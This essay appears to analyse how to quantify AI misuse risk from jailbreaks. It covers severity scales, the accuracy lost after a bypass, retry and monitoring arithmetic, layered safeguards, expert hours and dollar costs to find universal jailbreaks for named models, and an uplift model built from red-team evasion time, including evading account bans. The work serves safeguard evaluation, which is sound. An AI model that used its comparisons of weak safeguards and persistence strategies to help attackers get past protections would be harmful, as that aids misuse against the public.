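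In August 2026, Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen "severalfold" as multiple models crossed a key threshold, a far bigger change than any in the 2025 report. Part of the increase may come from a change in scoring, because Concordia AI had launched a new version of the platform in July. Its previous report, in May, had found that safeguards against misuse were improving, so more capable models are a likelier explanation for the increase than weaker safeguards.

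The platform also compares models without a formula. It plots capability against safety and marks every model for which no other model has both a higher Capability Score and a lower Safety Score, a group Concordia AI calls the Risk Pareto Frontier. In the 2025 report, most of them were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety.

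Four hypothetical models, with capability and safety scored out of 100, show what the plot adds. The third column of numbers multiplies capability by the shortfall in safety, and the fourth averages the two. Neither formula is Concordia AI's.

| Model | Capability | Safety | Capability × (100 − safety) / 100 | Average of capability and (100 − safety) | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
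| A | 90 | 80 | 18 | 55 | Yes |
| B | 70 | 40 | 42 | 65 | Yes |
| C | 60 | 60 | 24 | 50 | No |
| D | 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 62.5 | Yes |

The product ranks C as more dangerous than A, and the average ranks them the other way round. Both formulas look reasonable, and the test results don't favour either. But B has higher capability and bypass scores than C, so any sensible formula would rate B as more dangerous. The frontier relies only on comparisons of this kind, so rescaling either score wouldn't change it as long as the models stayed in the same order on that score.

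The drawback is that the frontier doesn't rank the models on it. A, B and D are all on the frontier, and a regulator can't tell from the plot which of them to worry about most. The most capable model is always on the frontier, however good its safeguards, and so is the one with the weakest safeguards, even if it can do almost nothing. D would still be there if its capability were 1 instead of 50. Readers therefore also need a capability threshold, to rule out models that are unsafe only in the sense that they never refuse.

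The index has a related weakness when it is low. In 2025, the GPT and Claude families had consistently low Risk Indices in every domain, even though the most capable models were mostly proprietary ones like these. Their low indices depended on their safety scores, which a newly published universal jailbreak could make out of date long before the next quarterly report.

### Adding points, with a stop at zero

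In 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) to help developers judge how urgently to deal with a new jailbreak. It rates the jailbreak, not the model, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners because the industry had no consistent way to judge jailbreaks.

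An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has.
- Breadth is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models he needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily he can get hold of the technique.

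The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level, unless the capability gain is zero. In that case, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, whatever it would have scored on the other axes.

A plain sum shows why the exception is necessary. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a programme that pays researchers to find flaws in AI models, scores jailbreaks out of 10 with the formula

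score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, and BM is the share of tested models it affects. The other two terms cover how well the jailbreak adapts to different subjects and how dangerous the resulting output is. A jailbreak that worked on every model and every subject but produced nothing dangerous would still score 7, although 0DIN's separate eligibility threshold may exclude such cases.

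Multiplying the scores would avoid this problem, because a zero on any axis would make the total zero, but it would also give a zero to some jailbreaks that could do harm. Anthropic gives a technique zero for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted researcher is keeping it confidential, and zero for breadth if it works on only a single vulnerability. The confidential technique could still leak, and a single vulnerability in widely used software could be disastrous. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new can't do much harm even if everyone knows about it, so it makes sense for capability gain to be the only axis where a zero overrides the other scores.

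Adding the scores is somewhat like multiplying the quantities behind them, because Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it, as on a logarithmic scale. If each extra point on any axis meant three times the danger, a jailbreak with one more point for capability gain and one more for breadth would be nine times as dangerous. Zero has no logarithm, so a scale of this kind has to treat "no gain at all" as a special case, which the stop does.

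But the arithmetic works only if a point means the same on every axis, and Anthropic doesn't claim to have measured whether it does. A point for discoverability may mean ten times as many attackers, while a point for capability gain means twice the chance that they succeed. Assessors could then agree on every score and still rank two jailbreaks in the wrong order.

The scale measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious. If the same kind of jailbreak lets a present-day model find it, the capability gain is zero and the rating is CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a jailbreak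 counts as severe only if it goes beyond what is widely available or substantially reduces the expertise, time or resources that an attack requires.

Because the baseline is current, a severity rating can fall even if nobody fixes anything. If a rival developer releases a model that can do the same things without a jailbreak, the rating drops to zero, even though attackers now have more help than before.

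The capability axis mainly measures whether the output is useful to experts "and not only novices". A jailbreak gets the top score if it produces expert-quality work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. This scoring suits attacks on well-defended systems but may suit ordinary extortion less well, because the main danger there could be modest help to many unskilled attackers.

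Anthropic allows assessors to raise the provisional level but never to lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer has no quick fix, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another. This discretion is sensible because four scores can't cover everything. The one-way rule guards against a developer playing down a serious jailbreak, but it also prevents assessors from correcting a level that is too high. In late November 2026, Anthropic still described the scale as an early draft.

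### How much capability survives a bypass

Anthropic's scale accounts for the quality of a jailbroken model's output, which accuracy × compliance leaves out. The capability gain is lower if only some of the output works and an expert has to pick out the good parts. A jailbreak can get a model to answer but also make the answer worse, for example by making the model play a role, write in code or work through a long, confusing prompt.

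Souly, Lu and colleagues found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) that many reported jailbreaks were "empty", meaning the model no longer refused but its reply was useless. Graders that counted every non-refusal as a success rated these jailbreaks far more effective than human judges did. The StrongREJECT grader, which FAR.AI's toolkit also uses, gives refusals zero and scores other replies on how specific and convincing they are. Because it scores each reply as a whole, it avoids the problem in the ten-question example. But a specific and convincing reply can still be wrong, and an attacker may not find out until acting on it.

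The same paper found that the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to make models less capable. Measuring this loss for dangerous requests is hard, again because nobody wants to publish the correct answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues found a way around this in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025). They made models refuse harmless subjects such as mathematics, where it's easy to check an answer, and then used jailbreaks to get the models to answer anyway. They defined the jailbreak tax as

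jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

where the second accuracy counts only the questions that the jailbroken model answered. This separates the quality of the answers from the chance of getting one.

"The Jailbreak Tax" tested eight jailbreaks on five sets of questions. All eight got past models' refusals to answer mathematics questions, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. A model that normally solved 90 out of 100 problems would solve about seven after a drop that large. An attack success rate would still count this jailbreak as a success, even though the model has lost most of the ability the attacker wanted to use.

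Results on mathematics may overstate the loss of capability for some kinds of misuse, because one slip can ruin a long calculation, while a model may still recall a fact correctly during a role-play. Planning a cyberattack is probably more like the calculation. The artificial refusals are another weakness in the design, since a model newly trained to refuse mathematics may not behave like one that a developer has trained at length to refuse questions about weapons.

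By 2026, the loss looked much smaller for the best models. Zhu and colleagues found that the weakest Claude model lost about a third of its score on average, and the strongest about 8%. If a weak model normally scored 50 and a strong one 80, losses of that size would leave them with about 33 and 74, and the gap between them would grow from 30 points to about 40. A developer who measured the loss on last year's model and assumed the next one would lose as much would underestimate what an attacker could get from it.

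Dombrowski and colleagues found a similar trend when they removed safeguards by fine-tuning. They asked each model 100 harmless trivia questions and had another model rate the replies. After fine-tuning on the harmful examples, the smallest Llama model's score fell from 0.80 to 0.58, while the largest model's fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. The multiple-choice tests showed no such loss, probably because picking a letter is easier than writing a good answer. Refusal ablation hardly affected the Llama models' trivia scores.

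One could account for this loss by multiplying the product by the share of quality that survives. The smallest Llama model keeps 0.58 / 0.80, or about 73%, of its quality, so its score after harmful fine-tuning falls from 0.33 to 0.24. The largest keeps about 95%, so its score falls only from 0.68 to about 0.65. The largest model then scores 2.7 times as high as the smallest, compared with 2.1 times before. Trivia is a crude substitute for the skills an attacker needs, so the exact ratio means little. But leaving out the loss makes weak models look too dangerous compared with strong ones.

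An average jailbreak tax can also be the wrong figure to use, because attackers don't pick jailbreaks at random. Suppose one jailbreak works on 90% of requests but reduces the model's accuracy by 80%, and another works on 40% and reduces accuracy by 5%. If the model would normally answer every question correctly, the first gets correct answers to 18% of requests and the second to 38%. Ranking the jailbreaks by attack success rate would put the first on top, but a well-informed attacker would choose the second, especially if they could try again whenever it failed.

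## From an attack success rate to the cost of getting past safeguards

An attack success rate can't be used as the bypass probability b in H = N × b × (p₁ − p₀) × D. Testers often run an attack only once on each request, while a real attacker can try again after a refusal, change technique or switch to another model. But the attacker may also need thirty answers instead of one, and may lose their account on the third try.

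The attack success rate also doesn't measure effort. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that a success counts the same whether it took one query or the attacker's whole budget. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) compares a model that complies at once with one that refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. If the test allows ten attempts, both models have an attack success rate of 100%.

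### Trying again

Suppose each try works with probability p and the tries are independent. All n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one works with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

At p = 0.1, an attacker who makes 22 tries has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. At p = 0.01, the same chance takes about 230 tries. A developer who cuts the success rate of a single try from 10% to 1% therefore makes the attacker's work about ten times longer, without making eventual success ten times less likely.

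Monitoring can turn that delay into a barrier. Suppose that after each failed try the developer catches the attacker with probability d and bans him for good. His chance of succeeding before the ban is

p / (p + d − pd)

If d is 5%, he succeeds 69% of the time at p = 0.1 but only 17% of the time at p = 0.01. Without monitoring, he would succeed eventually at either rate. If he is monitored but can open new accounts, his chances are higher than those percentages but below 100%.

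### Why tries are not independent

Real attacks gain less from repetition than the formula predicts. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), an automated attack got GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to answer 54% of harmful requests within 50 tries. If each further batch of 50 tries had worked on 54% of the remaining requests, the model would have answered 98% of them all within 250 tries, but it answered only 75%.

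The likely reason is that some requests are much harder to get answered than others. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10% of the 100 requests in a benchmark. If every request has a 10% chance of being answered on each try, 22 tries per request will get about 90 of them answered. If ten requests always work and the other ninety never do, 22 tries will still get only ten answered. The measured success rate is 10% in both cases. Whenever requests differ in difficulty, putting the average p into the formula overstates how many an attacker can get answered by simply repeating the attack. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than simple repetition.

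*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that successes came early. One attack that refined its prompts step by step had 247 of its 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 at the first step, and by the third step it was adding far fewer successes. The most effective attack on the newer Fable 5.1 involved no refinement.

Researchers can show this by reporting a curve instead of a single rate. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) plots the share of harmful aims for which an attacker has found a working strategy after trying one, two, three and so on. For some aims, the attacker finds none within the budget. The area under the curve shows how early the successes come. If two models both end at 60%, the area is larger for a model that reached 60% on the first strategy than for one that reached it only on the last.

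A universal jailbreak that works on one request is likely to work on the others. An attacker who needs answers to 20 requests, each with an independent 10% chance of success on a single try, has practically no chance of getting all 20. If he instead has a 10% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, he has nearly a 10% chance of getting all 20, even though the average request is about equally likely to succeed in both cases.

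A universal jailbreak can also make attackers' chances of getting past safeguards correlated. If strong safeguards let through each of the 200 extortionists independently with a 5% chance, about ten get through each year. If there is instead a 5% chance each year that somebody publishes a universal jailbreak and all 200 use it, the average is still ten, but none get through in most years and all 200 do in a bad one. Expected harm is the same in both cases, but the difference matters a lot to a government planning for the worst year. Clymer and colleagues simulate the release of a universal jailbreak, after which everyone still working on an attack makes progress as if the model had no safeguards.

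### What persistence does to a product of scores

Multiplying capability by compliance also has a weakness when attackers can try repeatedly. A model that can answer 90% of dangerous questions but complies with 10% of requests scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, the same as a model that can answer 10% and complies with 90%.

If the attacker makes 22 independent tries at each question, the capable model's compliance rises from 10% to about 90%, which raises its score to 0.81. The weak model's compliance rises from 90% to almost 100%, which raises its score only to 0.10. Repeated tries can overcome a refusal, but they can't give the model knowledge it lacks. The weak model might guess a right answer, but the attacker would then have to recognise it among the wrong ones.

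If the capable model refuses the same 90% of requests every time, persistence doesn't help the attacker and the score stays at 0.09. So besides the two numbers in the product, we need to know how fast compliance rises with the attacker's effort. Without that, the cautious assumption is that a persistent attacker will eventually get most of the information the model can provide.

### Layers of safeguards

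Most developers of leading models use several safeguards at once, so an attacker has to get past all of them. Suppose one layer misses 20% of harmful requests and another misses 5%. If they fail independently, both miss 0.20 × 0.05 = 1%. If every request that gets past the stronger layer also gets past the weaker one, both miss 5%, and the weaker layer adds nothing. In general, the combined miss rate is

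miss rate of one layer × share of those misses that the other layer also misses

Testing each layer separately shows how often requests get past the model's refusals, but not how often those same requests also get past the classifiers. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, leaving 8.5% for the classifiers to catch. If the classifiers missed 10% of all the requests (an invented figure), the share getting past both layers could be anywhere from 0% to 8.5%. It would be 0.85% if the two layers failed independently.

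Layers of safeguards are likely to share failures because developers may train them on similar examples, and attackers look specifically for requests that get past every layer. A monitor that is less capable than the model it checks may also misinterpret a conversation that the model interprets correctly. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) recommends independent filters on requests and replies, along with monitors that read the model's internal activity, which can be harder to evade than filters that read only text.

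Layered safeguards also make it harder to count successful attacks. According to Anthropic, when Fable 5's classifiers detect a cybersecurity request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined a researcher's apparent jailbreaks of Fable 5 and concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5. Anthropic said the rest contained only general, public information. This is the developer's own account, but it shows how a tester who counts every answer could end up measuring a different model.

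The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests testing each safeguard component separately, then combining the results to estimate how much the safeguards slow attackers down. Time is a more natural measure for this than a miss rate, since a ban or an identity check delays an attacker even if he eventually gets through.

### Hours of expert work

AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the older model and more than 7 hours to jailbreak the newer one, about 40 times as long. The jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. By then, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

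The time needed to jailbreak a model depends heavily on the subject of the request. The talk *State of Jailbreaks* describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into them. It found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its robustness, so analysts can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to jailbreak.

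AISI's latest published jailbreaking time appears to be from its spring 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Today reports that in about six hours of testing, AISI found a way past the safeguards that worked on every malicious prompt prepared for the test. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that it worked even when the model was carrying out multi-step tasks. The six-hour figure is for cybersecurity and the seven-hour figure is for biology, so they are not directly comparable and don't show that safeguards got weaker.

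Expert hours are easy to understand, and they distinguish copying a known trick from inventing a new one. But a single search is a small sample. If experts find jailbreaks at a constant random rate, the search times for two equally well-protected models will differ by a factor of 40 or more about once in twenty comparisons. In AISI's case there is other evidence that the difference was real, because the quick jailbreak used a publicly known weakness and the slow one required a new technique.

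When testers find no jailbreak, their hours give only a lower bound on the average time needed to find one. HEAL Security reports Anthropic's claim that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak. On the same assumption of a constant rate, 1,000 hours without success imply with 95% confidence that finding one takes at least 330 hours on average. However, this evidence is weaker if many testers try the same ideas. Within days of the release, a well-known jailbreaker announced that he had got past the safeguards.

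Automation makes the hours spent finding a jailbreak harder to interpret. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once somebody has built such a tool, finding the next jailbreak may take few human hours but many queries, which require computing and increase the risk of detection.

### Computing per success

Computing effort is easier to measure consistently than human effort. Ehghaghi and colleagues count the arithmetic operations in an attack, including those of the target model and of any model that helps write the prompts. They plot the share of requests answered against the average computing used per request. Their main measure is the amount of computing the attack needs to succeed on half the requests.

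They tested ten open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, using three kinds of attack and at most ten queries per request. For Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the results by model size were:

| Attack | Model size (parameters) | Success rate within ten queries | Operations to reach 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made prompts | 0.5 billion | 99% | 8.2 trillion |
| Ready-made prompts | 7 billion | 94% | 22.8 trillion |
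| Search using the model's weights | 0.5 billion | 99% | 20 trillion |
| Search using the model's weights | 7 billion | 73% | 400 trillion |

Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger models resist the weight-based attack much better, since it takes 20 times as much computing. But most of that increase comes from measuring the attack in operations. Each query to a model with about 15 times as many parameters takes about 15 times as many operations, so the attack would have needed far more computing even without any extra tries. An attacker who uses a company's hosted model pays the company's price per query rather than paying directly for the computing.

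The attacks also use very little compute in absolute terms. Even the more compute-intensive attack took at most about ten hours on a single graphics processor for 200 requests, or three minutes each. These figures are more useful for comparing safeguards than for judging whether anyone has the resources to break them.

Safety training made one Qwen 3 model harder to break with an attack that rewrites its prompts after each refusal, whose success rate fell from 98% to 75%. But the same training raised the success rate of the weight-based attack from 36% to 67%. The computing needed to break the safety-trained model also varied about fivefold between types of harm, with harassment needing the most and cybercrime the least. An average over all harmful requests would therefore overstate how well the model resists the extortionist, who wants help with cybercrime.

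*TRACE* (2026) offers a simpler measure that works with any unit of effort:

cost per success = average spending per request / attack success rate

If an attacker spends $2 per request and succeeds on 20% of them, each success costs $10 on average. Dividing this by the cost per success on the same model without defences shows how many times more expensive the defences make an attack. The average can include requests that never succeed, and an attacker who needs an answer to one of those can't get it for $10.

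*Beyond Attack Success Rate* instead gives each successful attack less credit the more queries it took. The resulting score distinguishes quick jailbreaks from slow ones, but it is neither a probability nor a cost, so it can't go into the formula for expected harm.

### Coverage of known techniques

A third approach is to check whether a model resists known attacks. Timm and colleagues, at FAR.AI, assembled 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer chose, on requests about five domains of threat: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of these domains.

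| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert choices | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. An experienced attacker would therefore need far fewer tries than the number used to calculate the $58 figure.

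The dollar figures also depend on how FAR.AI calculates them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards at $24. The technical report gives $206 for an attacker who screens each combination on eight requests, retests the promising ones on about a hundred, and stops at the first that passes. An attacker who skips the screening would pay $954. The $24 figure appears to be total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, which makes each jailbreak look cheap when many are variations on the same idea. The $206 estimate corrects for these near-duplicates.

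For the two strongest models, the cost is a statistical lower bound. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share that would work is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. That sets a minimum average cost for random search, but a lucky attacker might pay less, and an expert wouldn't search at random. FAR.AI says the costs assume an attacker who already has its tools.

In biology, random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models, but grading errors may have hidden some. When Timm and colleagues checked their automated graders against human judgements, the graders had missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks. If they missed a third of every jailbreak's successes, even one that worked on every request would score only about 67%, short of the 75% needed to count as universal. The errors can't be quite that evenly spread, because expert-chosen combinations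 produced ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues say the missed successes don't change their comparison between models, which seems right given how much the models' results differ.

A model that fails this test has a serious problem, since anyone can find the ingredients of the attacks. A pass is weaker evidence because the test leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, including the automated one that AISI used against the best-defended systems. OpenAI similarly checks Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing, which shows that those jailbreaks no longer work but not how much effort it would take to find a new one.

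Attackers can also choose which model to jailbreak. If two models would help them equally well, but one costs $58 to jailbreak and the other costs $14,000, the second model's safeguards do little to stop anyone with access to both. Those safeguards matter when the second model can do something that the first can't.

### Would ten hours deter anyone?

Some critics of current safeguards argue that about ten hours of work is enough to jailbreak practically any model, and that this would hardly deter an attacker prepared to spend months obtaining materials and learning laboratory techniques. A six-month project at 40 hours a week takes roughly 1,000 hours, so ten hours of jailbreaking would add about 1%.

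One reply is that the ten-hour figure is out of date or refers to the wrong requests. Developers have improved their classifiers, especially for biological weapons. In one disputed case, a red team's quick success involved a chemical weapon, which the developer's strongest protections didn't cover. The team later got past the biology filters too, but by its own rough estimate that took about 40 hours.

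This corrects the number but doesn't really answer the objection, because 40 hours is still only 4% of the project. The critics can also point out that an attacker with one narrow aim doesn't need a universal jailbreak, only answers on his own subject, which might take less time to get. Nobody seems to have published good measurements of how much less time that takes against the newest classifiers.

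The hours needed to find a jailbreak are only part of the difficulty of misusing a model. AISI's times are for specialists, and it expects a novice to take far longer to develop a similar attack. A search that takes thousands of queries also gives the developer many chances to notice, so even a quick search could end in a ban or a call to the police. And the attacker may not know whether the answer he gets is correct, particularly if the jailbreak has made the model less accurate.

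The critics are probably right about a well-funded team that includes a skilled jailbreaker, at least if it can avoid detection. But for a novice working alone, the same safeguards could be the hardest part of the project or even make him give up. Clymer and colleagues account for this difference by estimating how long different attackers would persist, instead of asking whether a fixed number of hours would deter them all.

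## A model that turns jailbreaking time into expected harm

Clymer and colleagues estimate misuse risk from the time an attacker loses to safeguards. They treat an attempt at misuse as a project that the attacker will give up after a certain time. The hours he spends getting past safeguards leave him fewer for the attack itself, so he gets less done and is less likely to succeed. Their method, which they call an uplift model, converts the lost time into a change in expected harm per year.

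The formula H = N × b × (p₁ − p₀) × D divides attackers into those who get past the safeguards and those who don't. The uplift model has no such division, and no bypass probability b. Any attacker can get some help from the AI assistant, and the expected harm depends on how much he can get in the time he is willing to spend.

### The inputs

| Symbol | Meaning | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|
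| a | Expected number of attempts per year | Threat-modelling experts |
| D | Expected damage per successful attempt | Threat-modelling experts |
| T | Time an attacker invests before stopping, which varies between attackers | Threat-modelling experts |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t without the assistant | Threat-modelling experts |
| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after time t with the pre-mitigation assistant | Experts, using dangerous capability evaluations |
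| Q | Harmful requests an attacker makes per month with the pre-mitigation assistant | Experts, using dangerous capability evaluations |
| E(r) | Total time needed to get past safeguards for r requests | Red-team exercise |

The two chances of success are curves instead of single numbers because a novice who works for six months is more likely to succeed than one who works for a month. Only E(r) comes from a test of the safeguards, and most of the other inputs are expert judgements.

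### How a red team measures evasion cost

Threat-modelling experts first write a set of harmful requests that a novice would need answered during an attack, covering each stage in realistic proportion. The people who build the safeguards must not see these requests, or they could tune the safeguards to them. If the real requests are too dangerous to show a red team, the developer can substitute safer ones, but must show that the safeguards block the substitutes as thoroughly as the real ones.

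The red team tries to get answers from the safeguarded assistant. Its members can take the requests in any order, reword them, split them up, and use anything a novice could use, including other AI models and black-market jailbreaks. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the pre-mitigation assistant would give, so a jailbreak that makes the answers much worse doesn't count as a full success. Plotting the number of requests each member gets fulfilled against the time spent gives an evasion cost curve for that member.

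The estimate is conservative only if the red team is better at jailbreaking than the novices it represents. Clymer and colleagues suggest hiring contractors with a record of breaking safeguards and paying them a wage plus a bonus for success. Members of the public could also take part and be paid only for the requests they get the model to answer. Nobody on the team should own shares in the developer, since a shareholder might want the safeguards to pass the test.

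Account bans need a separate test because red-teamers who kept getting banned would spend much of their time opening new accounts, and the results would be erratic. In the main exercise, the developer instead tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second red team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account. Experts adjust that time for illegal methods the team can't try, such as using a stolen identity.

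Suppose a red-teamer spends 16 hours getting 20 answers, and the developer would have banned him three times. If the second team needs 16 hours to get around each ban, evading the safeguards takes 16 + 3 × 16 = 64 hours, or 3.2 hours per answer, with three quarters of that time spent getting around bans.

The developer also has to imitate how quickly it fixes jailbreaks. In the paper's example, the developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. A red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could finish the whole set of requests in that time, while a real attacker might use only three answers a day. In the exercise, the developer therefore applies the fix after every three answers or 24 hours, whichever comes first.

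Finally, the developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the end of the exercise. Some red-teamers will have run out of time before finding a jailbreak, so the developer knows only that they needed longer than they had. Survival analysis, a branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, can handle such results. *Helpful to a Fault* uses it to study the time to a first jailbreak, and it could also help estimate E(r).

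### From evasion time to added harm

The harm that the safeguarded assistant adds is the risk with it minus the risk without it:

uplift = R(post) − R(none)

Each risk is the number of attempts times the damage per success times the average chance of success, taken over all the lengths of time that attackers invest:

R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt

R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt

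Here f_T(t) describes how common each length of time is, and p_post(t) is the chance of success after time t with the safeguarded assistant. Equation 2 in the paper, which gives R(none), has p_pre where p_none should be. This must be a misprint, since the paper defines p_none as the chance of success without the assistant. With p_pre, any safeguard that slowed attackers down would make the uplift negative.

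A developer can't easily measure p_post, so the model derives it from p_pre. An attacker with the pre-mitigation assistant makes r requests in time r/Q. With safeguards, the same requests take him r/Q + E(r). By then he has the same answers and should have made the same progress, so his chance of success is the same as it would have been at the earlier time:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Safeguards therefore stretch the success curve along the time axis. If every request costs the same extra time e, then E(r) = e × r and the equation becomes

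p_post(t) = p_pre(t / (1 + Q × e))

The whole project takes 1 + Q × e times as long.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose there are 10 attempts a year and each success causes $100 million of damage. Half the attackers work for one month and half for six. Without the assistant, each month adds 0.2 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, so p_none = 0.002t. With the pre-mitigation assistant, an attacker makes 100 requests a month and each month adds 1 percentage point, so p_pre = 0.01t.

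The average attacker works for 3.5 months, which gives a 0.7% chance of success without the assistant and a 3.5% chance with the pre-mitigation version. Expected harm is $7 million a year without the assistant and $35 million with the pre-mitigation version, so an assistant without safeguards would add $28 million a year.

Now suppose that getting past the safeguards takes 0.02 months per request, which is 3.2 hours in a working month of 160 hours. The project takes 1 + 100 × 0.02 = 3 times as long, and the average chance of success falls to about 1.17%. Expected harm is then $11.7 million, of which the assistant adds about $4.7 million. Other evasion costs give these results:

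| Evasion time per request | How many times longer the project takes | Uplift according to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $28 million a year |
| 0.001 months (about 10 minutes) | 1.1 | $24.8 million |
| 0.005 months (48 minutes) | 1.5 | $16.3 million |
| 0.02 months (3.2 hours) | 3 | $4.7 million |
| 0.04 months (6.4 hours) | 5 | $0 |
| 0.09 months (14.4 hours) | 10 | −$3.5 million |

The 48-minute row shows how much identity checks can matter. If the red-teamer who needed 64 hours for 20 answers could have opened new accounts at no cost, he would have needed only 16 hours, or 48 minutes per request. The uplift would be $16.3 million instead of $4.7 million.

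By contrast, a universal jailbreak that takes 10 hours to find and then works on every request delays each attacker by only 0.0625 months in total, and the uplift is still about $27.4 million. Even if the search took a month, the six-month attackers, who cause most of the harm, would have five months with an unprotected assistant. The uplift would then be $19 million, assuming that the one-month attackers did not use the assistant.

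The time experts need to find a first universal jailbreak is therefore a poor guide to risk unless we also know how long the jailbreak keeps working. Suppose the developer fixed jailbreaks so quickly that the attacker had to spend 10 hours finding a new one for every 8 hours of productive work. The project would take 2.25 times as long, and the uplift would fall from $27.4 million to about $8.6 million.

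### When the formula gives a negative answer

At 14.4 hours per request, the formula implies that the safeguarded assistant makes the world safer than having no assistant, because attackers waste time trying to jailbreak it. A few might, but most attackers who were getting nowhere would go back to their other tools, so their chance of success shouldn't fall much below p_none. The simplest correction is to use the higher of p_post and p_none, which makes the uplift zero in this case.

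The correction is still approximate, because an attacker can use the assistant for some questions and not others. He might spend 14 hours getting one answer that saves him a month of work, and look up the rest elsewhere. So an assistant can add some risk even if jailbreaking it isn't worth the time for the average request.

His other tools may include other companies' models, as Timm and colleagues warn. Suppose a rival model with weak safeguards already gives attackers a chance of 0.006t. The baseline risk is then $21 million instead of $7 million, and at 3.2 hours per request our assistant adds no risk, because attackers would do better with the rival. If the rival's developer fixed its safeguards, our unchanged assistant would again add $4.7 million.

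### Averaging evasion costs can hide the risk

The paper defines E(r) as a random variable because some people will find a jailbreak much faster than others. A developer who averages the red team's curves and puts the result into the equation can get a badly wrong answer.

Suppose half the attackers find a universal jailbreak in 10 hours and the other half need 14.4 hours for every request. The first half add about $13.7 million of expected harm, and the second half give up on the assistant and add none. If the developer first averages the two curves of evasion time, the project appears to take about 5.5 times as long for everyone. That is too long for the assistant to be worth using, so the estimated uplift is zero. The developer should instead calculate the risk for each curve and then average the risks.

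### Which way the six assumptions err

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They acknowledge that some are false but say developers can make all of them conservative, so that any error would overstate the risk. Without such adjustments, most of the assumptions are more likely to understate the risk than overstate it.

The first assumption is that novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks. If an assistant becomes good enough for someone to finish in ten days, the model leaves that person out and underestimates the risk.

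The second assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed and they are spread evenly over the year. But the assistant may draw in new attackers. In the example with 3.2 hours per request, five extra attempts a year would add $5.8 million, more than the $4.7 million the formula gives. If fear of being reported to the police deters people, the formula overestimates the harm instead.

The model also assumes that attempts are independent. Dependence between them doesn't change expected harm directly, but it can make the success curves wrong. Attackers who share what they learn will do better than the curves predict, and later attacks will be harder if the first leads governments to tighten security.

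The fourth assumption is that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attack takes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of uplift: a higher chance that an attack succeeds, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to attack richer or better-defended victims. The uplift model includes only the first. The second would raise a and the third would raise D, so omitting them understates the risk.

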